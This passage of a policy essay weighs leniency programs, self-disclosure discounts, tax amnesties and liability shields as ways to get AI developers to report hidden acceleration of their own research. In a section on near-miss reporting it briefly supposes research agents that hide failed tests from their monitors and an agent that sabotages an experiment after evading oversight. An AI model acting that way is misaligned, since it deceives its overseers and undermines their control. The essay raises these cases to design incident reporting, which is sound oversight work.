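| No damages | 29 percent |
| Every member owes $30 million | 47 percent |
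| Confessor owes $30 million, other members owe $90 million | 29 percent |
| Confessor owes nothing, other members owe $30 million | 18 percent |

Damages make the cartel more stable if the confessor owes the same damages as everyone else. If the others owe three times as much, as they would in the United States, the threat of larger damages offsets the cost of confessing, at least with these numbers.

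Experimental evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. Lapenta describes a 2021 experiment by Bodnar and colleagues in which groups of three participants repeatedly set prices for identical goods, and could collude and then apply for leniency. When victims could claim damages, cartels lasted longer and leniency applications dropped notably, though the drop was not statistically significant.

The timing fits less well. Lapenta looked at nine European jurisdictions that had recently introduced private damages rules. Applications then fell in most of them, but in some the decline had started earlier. Applications also fell in the United States, where the rules on damages had not recently changed. Other explanations include better deterrence, more complicated cartels and authorities that relied so heavily on confessions that they stopped looking for cartels themselves. Harrington and Chang,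 whom Lapenta cites, found that leniency can increase the number of cartels if it draws enough staff away from other cases.

The UK and the EU disagree about the remedy. Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026) reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority wants to exempt the first applicant from all private damages claims, as in the last row of the table. Maria Jaspers, who heads the European Commission's cartel work, objects that victims would lose compensation and that later applicants would have less reason to come forward. The Commission often needs several applicants to prove its case.

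The Commission has focused on raising the risk of detection instead. About half of its cartel investigations now begin without a leniency application, and Freshfields' *European Commission Says Leniency Returns* reports that the Commission intends to keep roughly that balance. The Commission screens public data, including companies' earnings calls, and runs an anonymous whistleblower channel. Freshfields doubts that the Commission's easier application process alone explains the recovery.

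### A secret with only one owner

A company hiding the acceleration of its own research has no fellow offender who might confess first. If OpenAI confessed to hiding a threefold speedup, the authority would learn nothing about whether Anthropic was hiding one. In the payoff table, q would be zero, and A would stay silent whenever that gave it a better outcome than confessing alone. With no race to confess, its decision would depend only on the discount, the chance of detection and the value of the secret.

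If five developers were each hiding their own acceleration, forgiving only the first to report would give the other four another reason to keep quiet. The rule denying leniency to leaders and originators would be worse still, because a company acting alone is always the originator.

Other parts of the antitrust program would still be useful. A developer might suspect in March that it had crossed a reporting threshold but need until June to measure its speedup. A marker would let it date its report to March and supply the evidence later, though it would lose that protection if it missed the deadline. Courts could also bar shareholders and competitors from using the report in lawsuits, as EU courts protect leniency statements.

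Some outsiders know part of the secret, and a law could try to recreate the race by making them answerable for their own silence.

A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer knows how many the developer is using and how heavily. Suppose the law requires providers to report customers whose computing passes a set level, with a $10 billion penalty for deliberately failing to report and a 10 percent chance of detection. A provider that would lose $500 million in profit by reporting expects to lose $1 billion by keeping quiet, so it reports. The provider doesn't gain what the developer gains from secrecy, so a much smaller penalty is enough to make it report.

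The developer would know this and expect the authority to find out anyway. But the authority would learn mainly how much computing the developer used, and little about what it was for. Google also owns its data centers, so it has no outside provider that could report it. If the law applied only to rented chips, other developers would have one more reason to build their own data centers.

Auditors know more about the research itself. An auditor who signs a false report of a company's pace shares in the offense, like a cartel member, and could earn leniency by confessing. The company would then have reason to worry that the auditor might turn it in. But a company that can choose its auditor may pick one that asks few questions, and it can deceive the auditor instead of making it an accomplice. An honest auditor needs only a duty to report what it finds and protection from the client's lawsuits.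 Leniency would mainly serve auditors who had already helped with a cover-up, and too much leniency would make helping less risky.

Joint ventures are the arrangement most like a cartel. If two developers train a model together and both know that its agents have doubled the pace of research, both could have a duty to report. Either could then expose the other, and the payoff table would apply almost unchanged. The companies would still have a shared project to protect, and a company that feared being reported might do its most sensitive work alone.

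Under the US antitrust policy, a buyer that finds a cartel in the company it is acquiring can earn a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it. The buyer has to report the cartel before the deal closes and give the Antitrust Division time to act. A buyer of an AI developer could get similar protection for reporting acceleration that the seller had hidden. This would help only when someone was buying a developer, and the seller might hide the evidence from buyers too.

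### Agreements to slow down together

If the law let competing developers agree to pace their work, they would have a shared rule, and leniency could reward a member that confessed to breaking it. For example, four developers might promise to spend no more than 20 percent of their computing on automated research, with an outside monitor checking their records.

In most cases, though, only one company would be in breach. Fixing prices takes at least two companies, and each knows what the other did. A developer that secretly raised its share to 40 percent would hide this from the other members as carefully as from the monitor, because they might do the same if they found out. The other members would therefore be unable to confess to the breach and would have no need to.

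However, two members might share an undeclared data center, or all four might agree to give the monitor false figures because they all wanted to go faster. Such a conspiracy would work like a cartel, and leniency for the first to confess could break it up in the same way. The monitor would have to be independent of the members, since they would be the conspirators.

The agreement could also create a weaker race to confess among members that cheated separately, by requiring the monitor to inspect every member closely whenever one of them confessed. Suppose two developers are cheating, each has a secret worth $10 billion, and the penalty is $20 billion. Detection or confession destroys the secret's value. The first developer to confess pays no penalty, and the second pays half. The monitor has a 10 percent chance of catching a silent cheater, which rises to 60 percent after another member confesses.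 If both stay silent, each expects to gain $7 billion. If only one confesses, it loses its secret but pays nothing, while the silent one expects to lose $8 billion.

If both confess and each is equally likely to be first, each expects to lose $5 billion. A company then does better by confessing only if it thinks the other is more than 70 percent likely to confess. In the cartel example, the threshold was 29 percent. The company also has to allow for the possibility that the other is honest and has nothing to confess, and the rule puts no pressure on a company that knows it is the only cheater.

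The inspections would have to be good enough to find cheating. If a confession raised the chance of detection only to 20 percent, a silent cheater would still expect to gain $4 billion after the other had confessed, so there would be no race to confess.

Motta and Polo's warning applies strongly here, because a developer could break the agreement, gain a lead, confess and keep what it had learned. Antitrust applicants have to try to repay their victims, and a pacing agreement would need an equivalent. A company that worked at double the agreed pace for six months would be six months ahead, and it might have to pause for that long while the others caught up. This remedy would be rough, because the monitor would have to estimate the speedup and the company's researchers could keep thinking during the pause.

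Leniency might also help the members of a pacing agreement keep their promises. Buccirossi and Spagnolo showed that a badly designed program can stabilize an illegal deal, because each party can threaten to report a partner that cheats. This is a fault in a price-fixing cartel, but the public may want a pacing agreement to hold. Developers that shared a data center or lent each other staff could report a partner's breach without fearing punishment for their own minor part in it.

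The monitor would also have to decide what to tell the other members after a confession. If it announced a serious breach, they might abandon the agreement and race to catch up. If it said nothing, they would go on limiting themselves while a rival was ahead, and would trust the monitor less when they found out. It could tell them how large the lead was and how long the pause would last, but keep the technical details confidential.

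## Reduced penalties for a single company that reports itself

Unlike a cartel member, a factory that dumps waste usually has no accomplice that might report first, so regulators in other fields offer reduced penalties that don't depend on what other companies do. If a hundred factories report separate violations, all of them can qualify. These programs are a closer model for AI than cartel leniency is, because a developer that hides its own acceleration also acts alone.

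### Discounts for polluters, bribe-payers and exporters

The EPA, the US environmental regulator, has run its Audit Policy since 1995. A civil penalty for pollution generally has two parts. One recovers the economic benefit, meaning what the company gained by not complying, and the other, the gravity-based penalty, reflects how serious the violation was. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays no gravity-based penalty, and the EPA will not recommend criminal prosecution. If a company meets every condition except finding the violation through an audit or a compliance system, the EPA reduces the gravity-based penalty by 75 percent and still will not recommend prosecution. The EPA may collect the economic benefit in both cases.

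Suppose a factory saved $2 million by putting off a repair and faces a gravity-based penalty of $8 million. If its own audit finds the violation and it reports, it pays at most $2 million. If an employee finds the violation by chance and the factory reports, it pays at most $4 million. If the EPA catches it first, it pays $10 million. Leaving other costs aside, reporting is worthwhile once the chance of the EPA catching it exceeds 20 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

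The company must report the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, and before the EPA would probably have learned of it some other way. It must also correct the problem, usually within 60 days, prevent a repeat and cooperate with the EPA. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. It also excludes a facility that committed the same or a closely related violation in the past three years.

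Two of these rules would cause trouble if a legislature copied them for AI. The 21 days start when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have happened, and Anthropic's informal Slack polls might have been enough, even though they were weak evidence. The EPA also gives no credit for a violation that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. If an AI law required regular measurements, a developer that crossed the threshold would always find out through them and could never earn the discount. The discount would have to reward something else, such as admitting that an earlier report was false.

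In March 2026 the Justice Department announced a single policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, covering crimes such as bribery and fraud. Under the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still hand over its illegal profits and compensate victims. According to Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), aggravating circumstances include the seriousness of the offense, how far it spread within the company, and past offenses.

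A company that reports in good faith, but too late or in a case too serious for prosecutors to drop, can still get what lawyers call a "near miss" deal. This is an agreement not to prosecute that lasts less than three years, requires no outside monitor, and sets a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the usual range. In all other cases, prosecutors decide the terms.

*The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces how the department developed these terms. Before 2016, companies that confessed to foreign bribery could only hope for leniency. A 2023 version of the policy presumed that prosecutors would drop the case, and the 2025 version promised that they would. The policy still sets no fixed deadline for reporting. In 2023 an official suggested that most reports made within about six months had counted as timely, but the department ruled that Albemarle, a chemicals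 company, was too late at about nine months. A company that receives an internal whistleblower complaint can still escape prosecution if it reports within 120 days.

A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes a policy that covers companies but not individuals. This is a weakness because executives decide whether to report, and full cooperation may mean giving evidence against themselves. Under antitrust leniency, managers who cooperate can share the company's protection.

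A company must also report to the right office. Kelley Drye warns that telling only a regulatory agency is not enough, although Andrews and colleagues note that prosecutors may make an exception for a good-faith mistake. If an AI developer's confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services revealed a crime, the developer would have no assurance of credit from federal prosecutors.

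The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, counts self-disclosure in a company's favor under its *Enforcement and Protective Measures* rules. It also holds a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation against the company. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) explains that the Bureau set out the benefits of disclosing and the risks of not disclosing in three memos from 2022 to 2024, then wrote them into its regulations.

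A company that finds a serious violation sends a brief first notice and has 180 days to supply the full account. If it meets the deadline, the Bureau treats the whole disclosure as made on the date of the first notice, much like an antitrust marker. Companies can combine a quarter's minor violations into one short report. But the Bureau decides how much weight a disclosure gets, and it can still refer the case for criminal prosecution. It gives no credit if the government has already learned of the violation elsewhere and begun an inquiry. Senior management must authorize the disclosure, so a tip from an employee acting without that approval does not count in the company's favor.

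Companies have come forward anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* reports that 55 percent of the disclosures the Bureau received and resolved in fiscal year 2005 involved no violation, and 42 percent ended in a warning letter. These figures are old, but they suggest that exporters reported many doubtful cases to be safe. An authority trying to learn about acceleration would want developers to do the same when they are unsure whether they have crossed a threshold.

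### Reports that the regulator cannot use

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA's staff remove names and identifying details, then publish information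 that other crews can learn from.

FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except for reports about accidents or crimes. A pilot also gets a dated receipt. If the FAA discovers the violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

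Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program with the FAA and usually a union. A committee with one member from each party reviews employees' reports and generally chooses training or another correction instead of punishment. The program excludes deliberate disregard for safety, crimes, drug or alcohol use, and falsified reports.

Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline gets a letter of correction instead of a fine if it reports an unintentional violation as soon as it finds it, before the FAA knows, and stops it immediately. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the program to disclose that it had missed mandatory checks for fuselage cracks on dozens of aircraft. An FAA supervisor who was too friendly with the airline then let it keep flying some of them for several days. After two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, the agency proposed a fine of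 $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

The table sets the main terms of these programs side by side.

| Program | Reporter | Reward | Deadline | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Company | No gravity-based penalty, or 75 percent off | 21 days after discovery | Repeat violations, serious harm or danger |
| Justice Department policy | Company | No prosecution, or a smaller fine | Reasonably prompt | Aggravating circumstances |
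| Export-control disclosure | Company | Smaller penalty, at the Bureau's discretion | First notice as soon as possible, full account within 180 days | Cases the government is already investigating |
| ASRS | Individual | No fine or license suspension | 10 days | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents |
| FAA voluntary disclosure | Airline | Letter of correction instead of a fine | Immediately after discovery | Deliberate acts, violations the FAA already knows about |

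### Who comes forward, and why

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to the EPA between 1995 and 2020, according to agency figures that EHS Daily Advisor quotes. The EPA cited serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times when refusing to reduce a penalty. One refusal followed a release that forced people nearby to evacuate, and another followed an employee's death. The EPA may have applied this exclusion leniently, but it is at least as likely that companies with such serious violations seldom asked for a reduction.

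Agencies took up self-policing partly because they lacked the staff to inspect everyone, and Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) noted that there had been little evaluation of whether it worked. The best evidence comes from *Coerced Confessions* (2008), in which Jodi Short and Michael Toffel built a comprehensive data set on the Audit Policy and looked at which facilities used it. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, such as an inspection, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

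The link between enforcement and self-reporting is open to dispute. Research published two years earlier found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased use of the policy, and regulators tend to inspect the facilities they suspect, which may simply have more to report. Still, the link fits the theory that companies confess because they think someone may catch them.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement away from them. Facilities that chose to report may already have decided to clean up, so the program probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. A 2010 study by the same researchers, of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993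 and 2003, found that companies kept their promises to police themselves more often when regulators watched them closely. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through.

An AI authority should be careful about rewarding a report with less scrutiny. It would have few companies to inspect anyway, and a developer could use a modest, accurate report about one project to keep inspectors away from another. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000) concluded from a model of the Audit Policy that, even for polluters, some inspections have to continue.

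Pfaff and Sanchirico also point out that a company that investigates itself may raise the chance that a regulator finds a violation, or may at least believe so, because the investigation could prompt a disgruntled employee to talk. The EPA partly addresses this by not routinely asking for companies' audit reports. The export rules further discourage companies from looking, because they count silence against a company only if it has uncovered the violation, so a company that never checks avoids the extra penalty.

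The evidence on the corporate criminal policies comes mostly from published settlements, which show what companies received for coming forward but not how many kept quiet. In 2016 General Cable, a manufacturer that reported bribery in time, got 50 percent off its fine. It still faced prosecution terms because senior executives had knowingly failed to put controls in place and the company had made more than $50 million in profits. Embraer, an aircraft maker that cooperated but had not reported itself, got 20 percent off that year. In 2023 Albemarle got 45 percent off even though it reported late.

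Reducing penalties for companies that report late or cooperate only after being caught weakens the incentive to report early. Suppose a company made $100 million from bribery and faces a $200 million fine. If it reports in time, it gives up the $100 million. If it stays silent and prosecutors catch it, it loses $300 million, so reporting is worthwhile when the chance of detection is above a third. If cooperating after being caught cuts the fine by 40 percent, the company loses only $220 million, and reporting is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is above about 45 percent. Prosecutors have good reasons to reward cooperation, but doing so means fewer companies report early.

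Andrews and colleagues, who are defense lawyers, say that for this reason some companies choose not to report. Besides legal fees and disruption, these companies want to avoid publicity, because the department publishes its decisions not to prosecute. If a published decision revealed hidden acceleration, rivals would learn what the developer had wanted to keep from them.

The EPA's results depend on inspectors who were visiting factories long before it offered a discount. AI has no comparable inspections. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they examine consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. They propose four levels of audit, of which only the highest could rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. Until audits improve, a developer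 offered an EPA-style discount would have less reason to report itself than a factory does, because its violations are less likely to be found.

### What the offshore tax amnesties collected

Some governments invite people to confess past offenses on special terms for a limited time. In February 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans hide money from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and agreed to hand over some customers' names. The next month the IRS offered to let other people with hidden accounts generally avoid criminal prosecution if they paid several years of back taxes with interest, plus a penalty of 20 percent of the account's highest balance.

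The IRS repeated the offer in 2011 with a 25 percent penalty and in 2012 with a 27.5 percent penalty. From 2014, the penalty was 50 percent for customers of banks already under public investigation. When the IRS announced in 2018 that it would close the program, it said that more than 56,000 taxpayers had come forward since 2009 and paid $11.1 billion, an average of about $198,000 each. Disclosures peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017.

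Large evaders took part in the 2009 US program for offshore tax evaders. The US Government Accountability Office examined closed cases and found that those with penalties above $1 million were about 6 percent of the total but brought in almost half the penalties. The threat that a bank would hand over its customers' names worked on people with a great deal to hide. This is encouraging for AI, where the largest secrets matter most, although the number of evaders who stayed hidden is unknown.

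The economists Niels Johannesen, Joel Slemrod and colleagues estimated from tax records that the enforcement campaign led about 60,000 people to disclose accounts worth roughly $120 billion. Most of them did so outside the amnesty, by starting to report their accounts without admitting that they had hidden them before. The government gained future taxes from them but lost most of the back taxes and penalties.

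Repeated amnesties can encourage people to wait. Suppose a tax evader with a $1 million account can settle now for $200,000. He expects another amnesty on the same terms in two years, with a 10 percent chance that the IRS will catch him first and take $500,000. Waiting then costs him $230,000 on average, but if two more years of evasion are worth $40,000 to him, his net cost is $190,000 and he does better by waiting. If he expects the next amnesty to take 25 percent of the account, waiting costs $275,000 on average, or $235,000 after his gains, and he does better by settling now.

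The rising penalties gave people a reason to report quickly. But in 2014 the IRS expanded a more lenient procedure for people who certified that their failure to report had not been willful, with a penalty of 5 percent or none. Some people who had come forward early and paid 20 or 25 percent could reasonably conclude that they should have waited.

### Opening an AI reporting duty with an amnesty

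A new duty to report acceleration would leave few past violations to forgive, because staying silent before it took effect was mostly legal. But an honest first report could still reveal that a developer had misled investors, filed an inaccurate summary with California, or skipped safeguards promised in its own safety framework. A developer in that position would want its first report to match its earlier statements.

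A false starting figure would also distort later reports. Suppose a developer has told officials that AI makes its research 1.2 times as fast, when the true figure is 2. If it repeats the 1.2 in its first report and the true figure rises to 2.4 by the end of the year, it must either keep lying or report that its speedup doubled in a few months. If the first report had been honest, the later one would have shown a 20 percent rise.

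A one-time 90-day amnesty could remove this motive. Developers would file their past measurements and the records behind them, and the authority would waive penalties for earlier misstatements about pace, but not for harm or skipped safeguards, for the reasons that apply to any leniency program. The law should fix the closing date and penalize later corrections more heavily, so that nobody expects to get better terms by waiting. But a state could waive only its own penalties. Shareholders could still sue over misleading statements, and only Congress could limit most of those claims.

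The IRS had customer names from UBS before it offered reduced penalties, and an AI authority would need a similar threat of detection. It might announce that auditors will start comparing developers' reports with their chip purchases and power bills once the reporting window closes. If nobody expects an inspection, the offer will mostly attract companies with little to report.

Some developers would probably copy the taxpayers who quietly began to comply. They could switch to accurate figures and attribute the change to a better measurement method. An authority that mainly wanted to know the current pace might tolerate this.

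The export-control rules offer a useful way to keep reports accurate after the window closes. They treat every statement to the Bureau as continuing in effect and require the company to correct it in writing when a material fact changes. Under a similar AI rule, a developer that reported a 1.3-fold speedup in March and learned in May that it had reached 2-fold would break the law by waiting for the next quarterly report. The authority would then have an offense to forgive, with a clear start date.

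### Near misses and competitive leads

A pilot who reports a near miss reveals almost nothing of commercial value. Other airlines can correct the same mistake without taking passengers from the pilot's employer. The pilot and the rest of the industry share an interest in the report, because a crash at any airline may frighten people away from all of them.

Some AI reports would be similar. Suppose a developer finds that its research agents have learned to hide failed tests from the software that monitors them. Other developers using similar agents would want to know, and the first developer would want to hear about such problems from them. A neutral body modeled on ASRS could collect these reports, remove the names and pass on the lessons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harmful events, but mainly to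 track what AI does after deployment. The system would also have to cover internal deployment to catch the failed-test problem.

The shared interest is weaker than in aviation. AI developers compete partly on their reputation for safety, so a rival might use another developer's incident to win customers. Removing names from reports also hides much less in a small industry. A pilot's report is one of about 100,000 a year, while readers could often guess which of five developers had a particular kind of agent.

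When a developer reports that AI has doubled its pace, its rivals gain at its expense by learning how far behind they are. Removing the developer's name would also eliminate most of the report's value. NASA can warn every pilot about a confusing approach chart without saying who misread it, but officials who learn that an unnamed developer has tripled its pace can't inspect that developer or ask whether its safeguards have kept up.

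Forgiveness under the FAA's programs also depends on the violation being a mistake, such as a pilot misreading an altitude. A company that hides its acceleration has usually done so deliberately, so an AI law modeled on those programs would exclude most of the conduct it was meant to bring to light. The Justice Department's policy is a better model here because it covers deliberate crimes and pairs reduced penalties with a threat to companies that stay silent.

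Many incidents would involve both kinds of information. If an agent sabotaged an experiment after running unsupervised for nine days, other developers would want to know how it evaded the monitor, but they would also learn from the nine days how much of its research the developer had automated. The law could let the developer describe the sabotage to the neutral body and report the details about its own pace of research confidentially to the authority. Without that option, the developer might withhold the whole incident to protect the part its rivals could use.

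The neutral body would need a guarantee that regulators could not use the reports it receives against the company, as in aviation. The authority could not give the same guarantee for figures about pace, because it would collect them to decide whether to act.

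## Safe harbors and liability shields offered to AI developers

A reduced penalty helps only a company that has broken a rule, and a company that speeds up its own research usually hasn't. A safe harbor may suit it better, because the company can read the conditions beforehand, meet them and know which liability it has avoided. But the term covers several protections, which would affect a developer's decision to report in different ways.

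Some laws protect the report itself, for instance by keeping it out of public records or stopping officials from using it as evidence. Other laws and bills protect a company from lawsuits over harm its products cause, if it publishes information about them. Antitrust exemptions let competitors share information without risking a collusion lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for outsiders who research and audit AI systems in good faith, but these give a developer no new reason to disclose its own pace.

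### Protecting the report

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) is an example of how the US government protects reports it wants to receive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the law lets companies voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. Without protection, a bank that found malicious software on its computers might not report it, because the report could reach journalists, customers' lawyers or the bank's regulator.

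The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share information several separate protections. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also lists limits on liability for sharing and a safeguard for legal privilege, so that a company doesn't lose the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice by reporting. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* also mentions protections related to regulatory use.

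Each protection preserves some of the value a secret would lose if its developer reported it. Suppose a developer has a secret worth $10 billion and a 10 percent chance of detection, and an unprotected report would cost it half the secret's value: $3 billion because rivals could request the report as a public record, $0.5 billion because details would come out in lawsuits, and $1.5 billion because regulators would slow the developer down. The table uses the formula from the basic calculation and assumes that the developer pays nothing for reporting.

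| Protections for the report | Share of secrecy value that survives | Smallest sufficient sanction for silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | $40 billion |
| Public-records exemption | 80 percent | $10 billion |
| Public-records exemption and a ban on use in lawsuits | 85 percent | $5 billion |
| Both, plus a ban on use by regulators | 100 percent | none needed |

A public-records exemption helps the most in this example, and it is the easiest protection to grant. California already exempts developers' summaries of internal-use risk. But even with every protection except the ban on regulators using the report, the company would report only if it feared a $5 billion sanction for staying silent, more than a thousand times the maximum fine in any of the three states with frontier AI laws. Without a sanction, it would report only if it expected regulators to cost it no more than $1 billion,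 the amount it already expects to lose by staying silent.

Officials can accept limits on how they use cybersecurity reports because a report is useful even if they only warn other targets. But they need to be able to act on a report of acceleration. A narrower rule would let them order an inspection and require better safeguards in response to a report, but not use the report itself as evidence for a fine. If a developer disclosed a threefold speedup and its records showed that it had skipped a required test in March, officials could send inspectors the next day, but they would need their own evidence of the skipped test to fine the developer for it.

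A company's lawyers would point out that inspectors find evidence easily once they know where to look, and would ask for a ban on using any evidence found through its report. But the company could then protect itself by listing every violation it knew of in the report. The law could avoid this by protecting only the figures on the pace of AI development and allowing the rest of the report to be used as usual.

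CISA 2015 itself would not help a developer that wanted to report its acceleration, because it covers only cyber threat indicators, meaning technical signs of an attack, and defensive measures. If a developer's agents had broken into another company's computers, it might share the malicious code they used, but a doubling of its research pace by the same agents would not be an indicator of an attack.

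The law's history also shows the risk of relying on temporary protection. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress let it lapse before extending it to January 30, 2026. It lapsed again, and Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) reports that the president signed another extension on February 3. Congress later moved the expiration date to December 11. The law was still due to expire on that date as of November 23, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

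The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep that provision, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed in July. A developer deciding whether to file quarterly figures on its pace would want to know that they would stay confidential. An AI law could protect every report already filed, even if Congress later let the reporting program end.

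The closest federal proposal for AI is Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Warner's fellow Democrats will control both chambers of Congress after winning the November midterms, which may help the bill. But a developer whose research doubled in pace without a mishap would have no incident to report.

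### Disclosure in exchange for protection from lawsuits

People injured by a product can often sue its maker. A liability shield removes or limits that right. Several recent proposals would give AI developers a shield if they disclosed more about their models or accepted outside checks.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency requirement. The bill concerns professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use AI to serve clients. If a doctor relied on an AI product that missed a tumor, the patient could still sue the doctor but generally could not sue the developer.

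To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deploying the product, and keep both up to date. The model card describes training data sources, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden prompts. The developer must also explain known failures to the professionals who use the product. It may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

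The shield does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud. A developer can also lose it by failing to update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new fault. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its product misses a certain kind of tumor, and it never updates the documents. If a patient is harmed on April 10 because the doctor didn't know about the fault, the shield would not protect the developer. A patient harmed on March 20 still could not sue the developer, unless it had acted recklessly.

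The Illinois General Assembly considered SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, under which a developer would not be liable for "critical harms". These are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

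To qualify for the shield, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report on release. It would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If it had already written a similar protocol, it could qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models. It could instead sign an agreement letting a federal agency study and evaluate its models.

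Policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes a more demanding exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers, and participation would be voluntary. Certified developers would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, they would get protection from tort claims (civil suits for injury or loss) when users misuse their models. They could still face claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws.

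California came closest to trying Ball's idea. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the state's bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's successive versions, in which legislators gradually removed the shield.

In an early version of the bill, certification was an affirmative defense, so a developer could defeat an injury claim by proving that a state-approved body had certified its model at the time. A later version only made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could rebut this with evidence that it had not. Legislators then removed the presumption too. Under the law that took its place, an audit that follows an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a jury may consider it and still find against the developer.

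*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state will approve independent verification organizations, but no developer has to hire one. These organizations will report annually on their own methods and funding, not on their findings about particular companies.

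| Proposal | What the developer provides | What it gains | Main exclusions | Data on internal acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Public model card and specification; guidance for professionals | Immunity for errors when professionals use the product for clients | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud | None |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Public safety protocol and transparency report, or one of the alternatives | Immunity for critical harms | Harm caused intentionally or recklessly | None |
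| California SB 813, as signed | Voluntary audit | A court can consider the audit | No immunity | None |
| Ball's proposal | Certification by a private body | Protection from tort claims over users' misuse | Civil rights and consumer protection claims | None listed, but internal models could fall within its scope |

None of the proposals specifically requires data on internal acceleration. The RISE Act comes closest, with a clause that covers documents guiding "automated schemes in which an artificial intelligence system trains another". Under that clause, a developer whose agents train its next model might have to publish the principles the agents apply, but not how much the agents speed up the work.

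Ball's proposal has the most suitable scope because he argues for regulating companies instead of individual models. His regime could cover a company's research practices and every model it builds, including those it uses only internally. His examples of what a developer should do include testing for security flaws and letting the government examine models before release. They don't include measuring the pace of research, though a certifying body could add that.

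The other proposals are tied to products, so the companies with the most to hide would have the least reason to take part. A developer that kept its best system for its own researchers would not need protection from claims over doctors' use or outsiders' misuse. SB 3444 does cover harm from a model acting on its own, which an internal model could cause, but it requires the developer to publish a transparency report when the model is released. A court might therefore refuse the shield for an unreleased model, and the developer would have disclosed its protocol without gaining protection.

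### What a shield would be worth

A legislature could also require developers to report figures on their pace of AI development to qualify for a liability shield. A developer would then weigh the shield's value against the secrecy it gave up. If it estimated a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost it $20 billion in damages, a complete shield would be worth $200 million.

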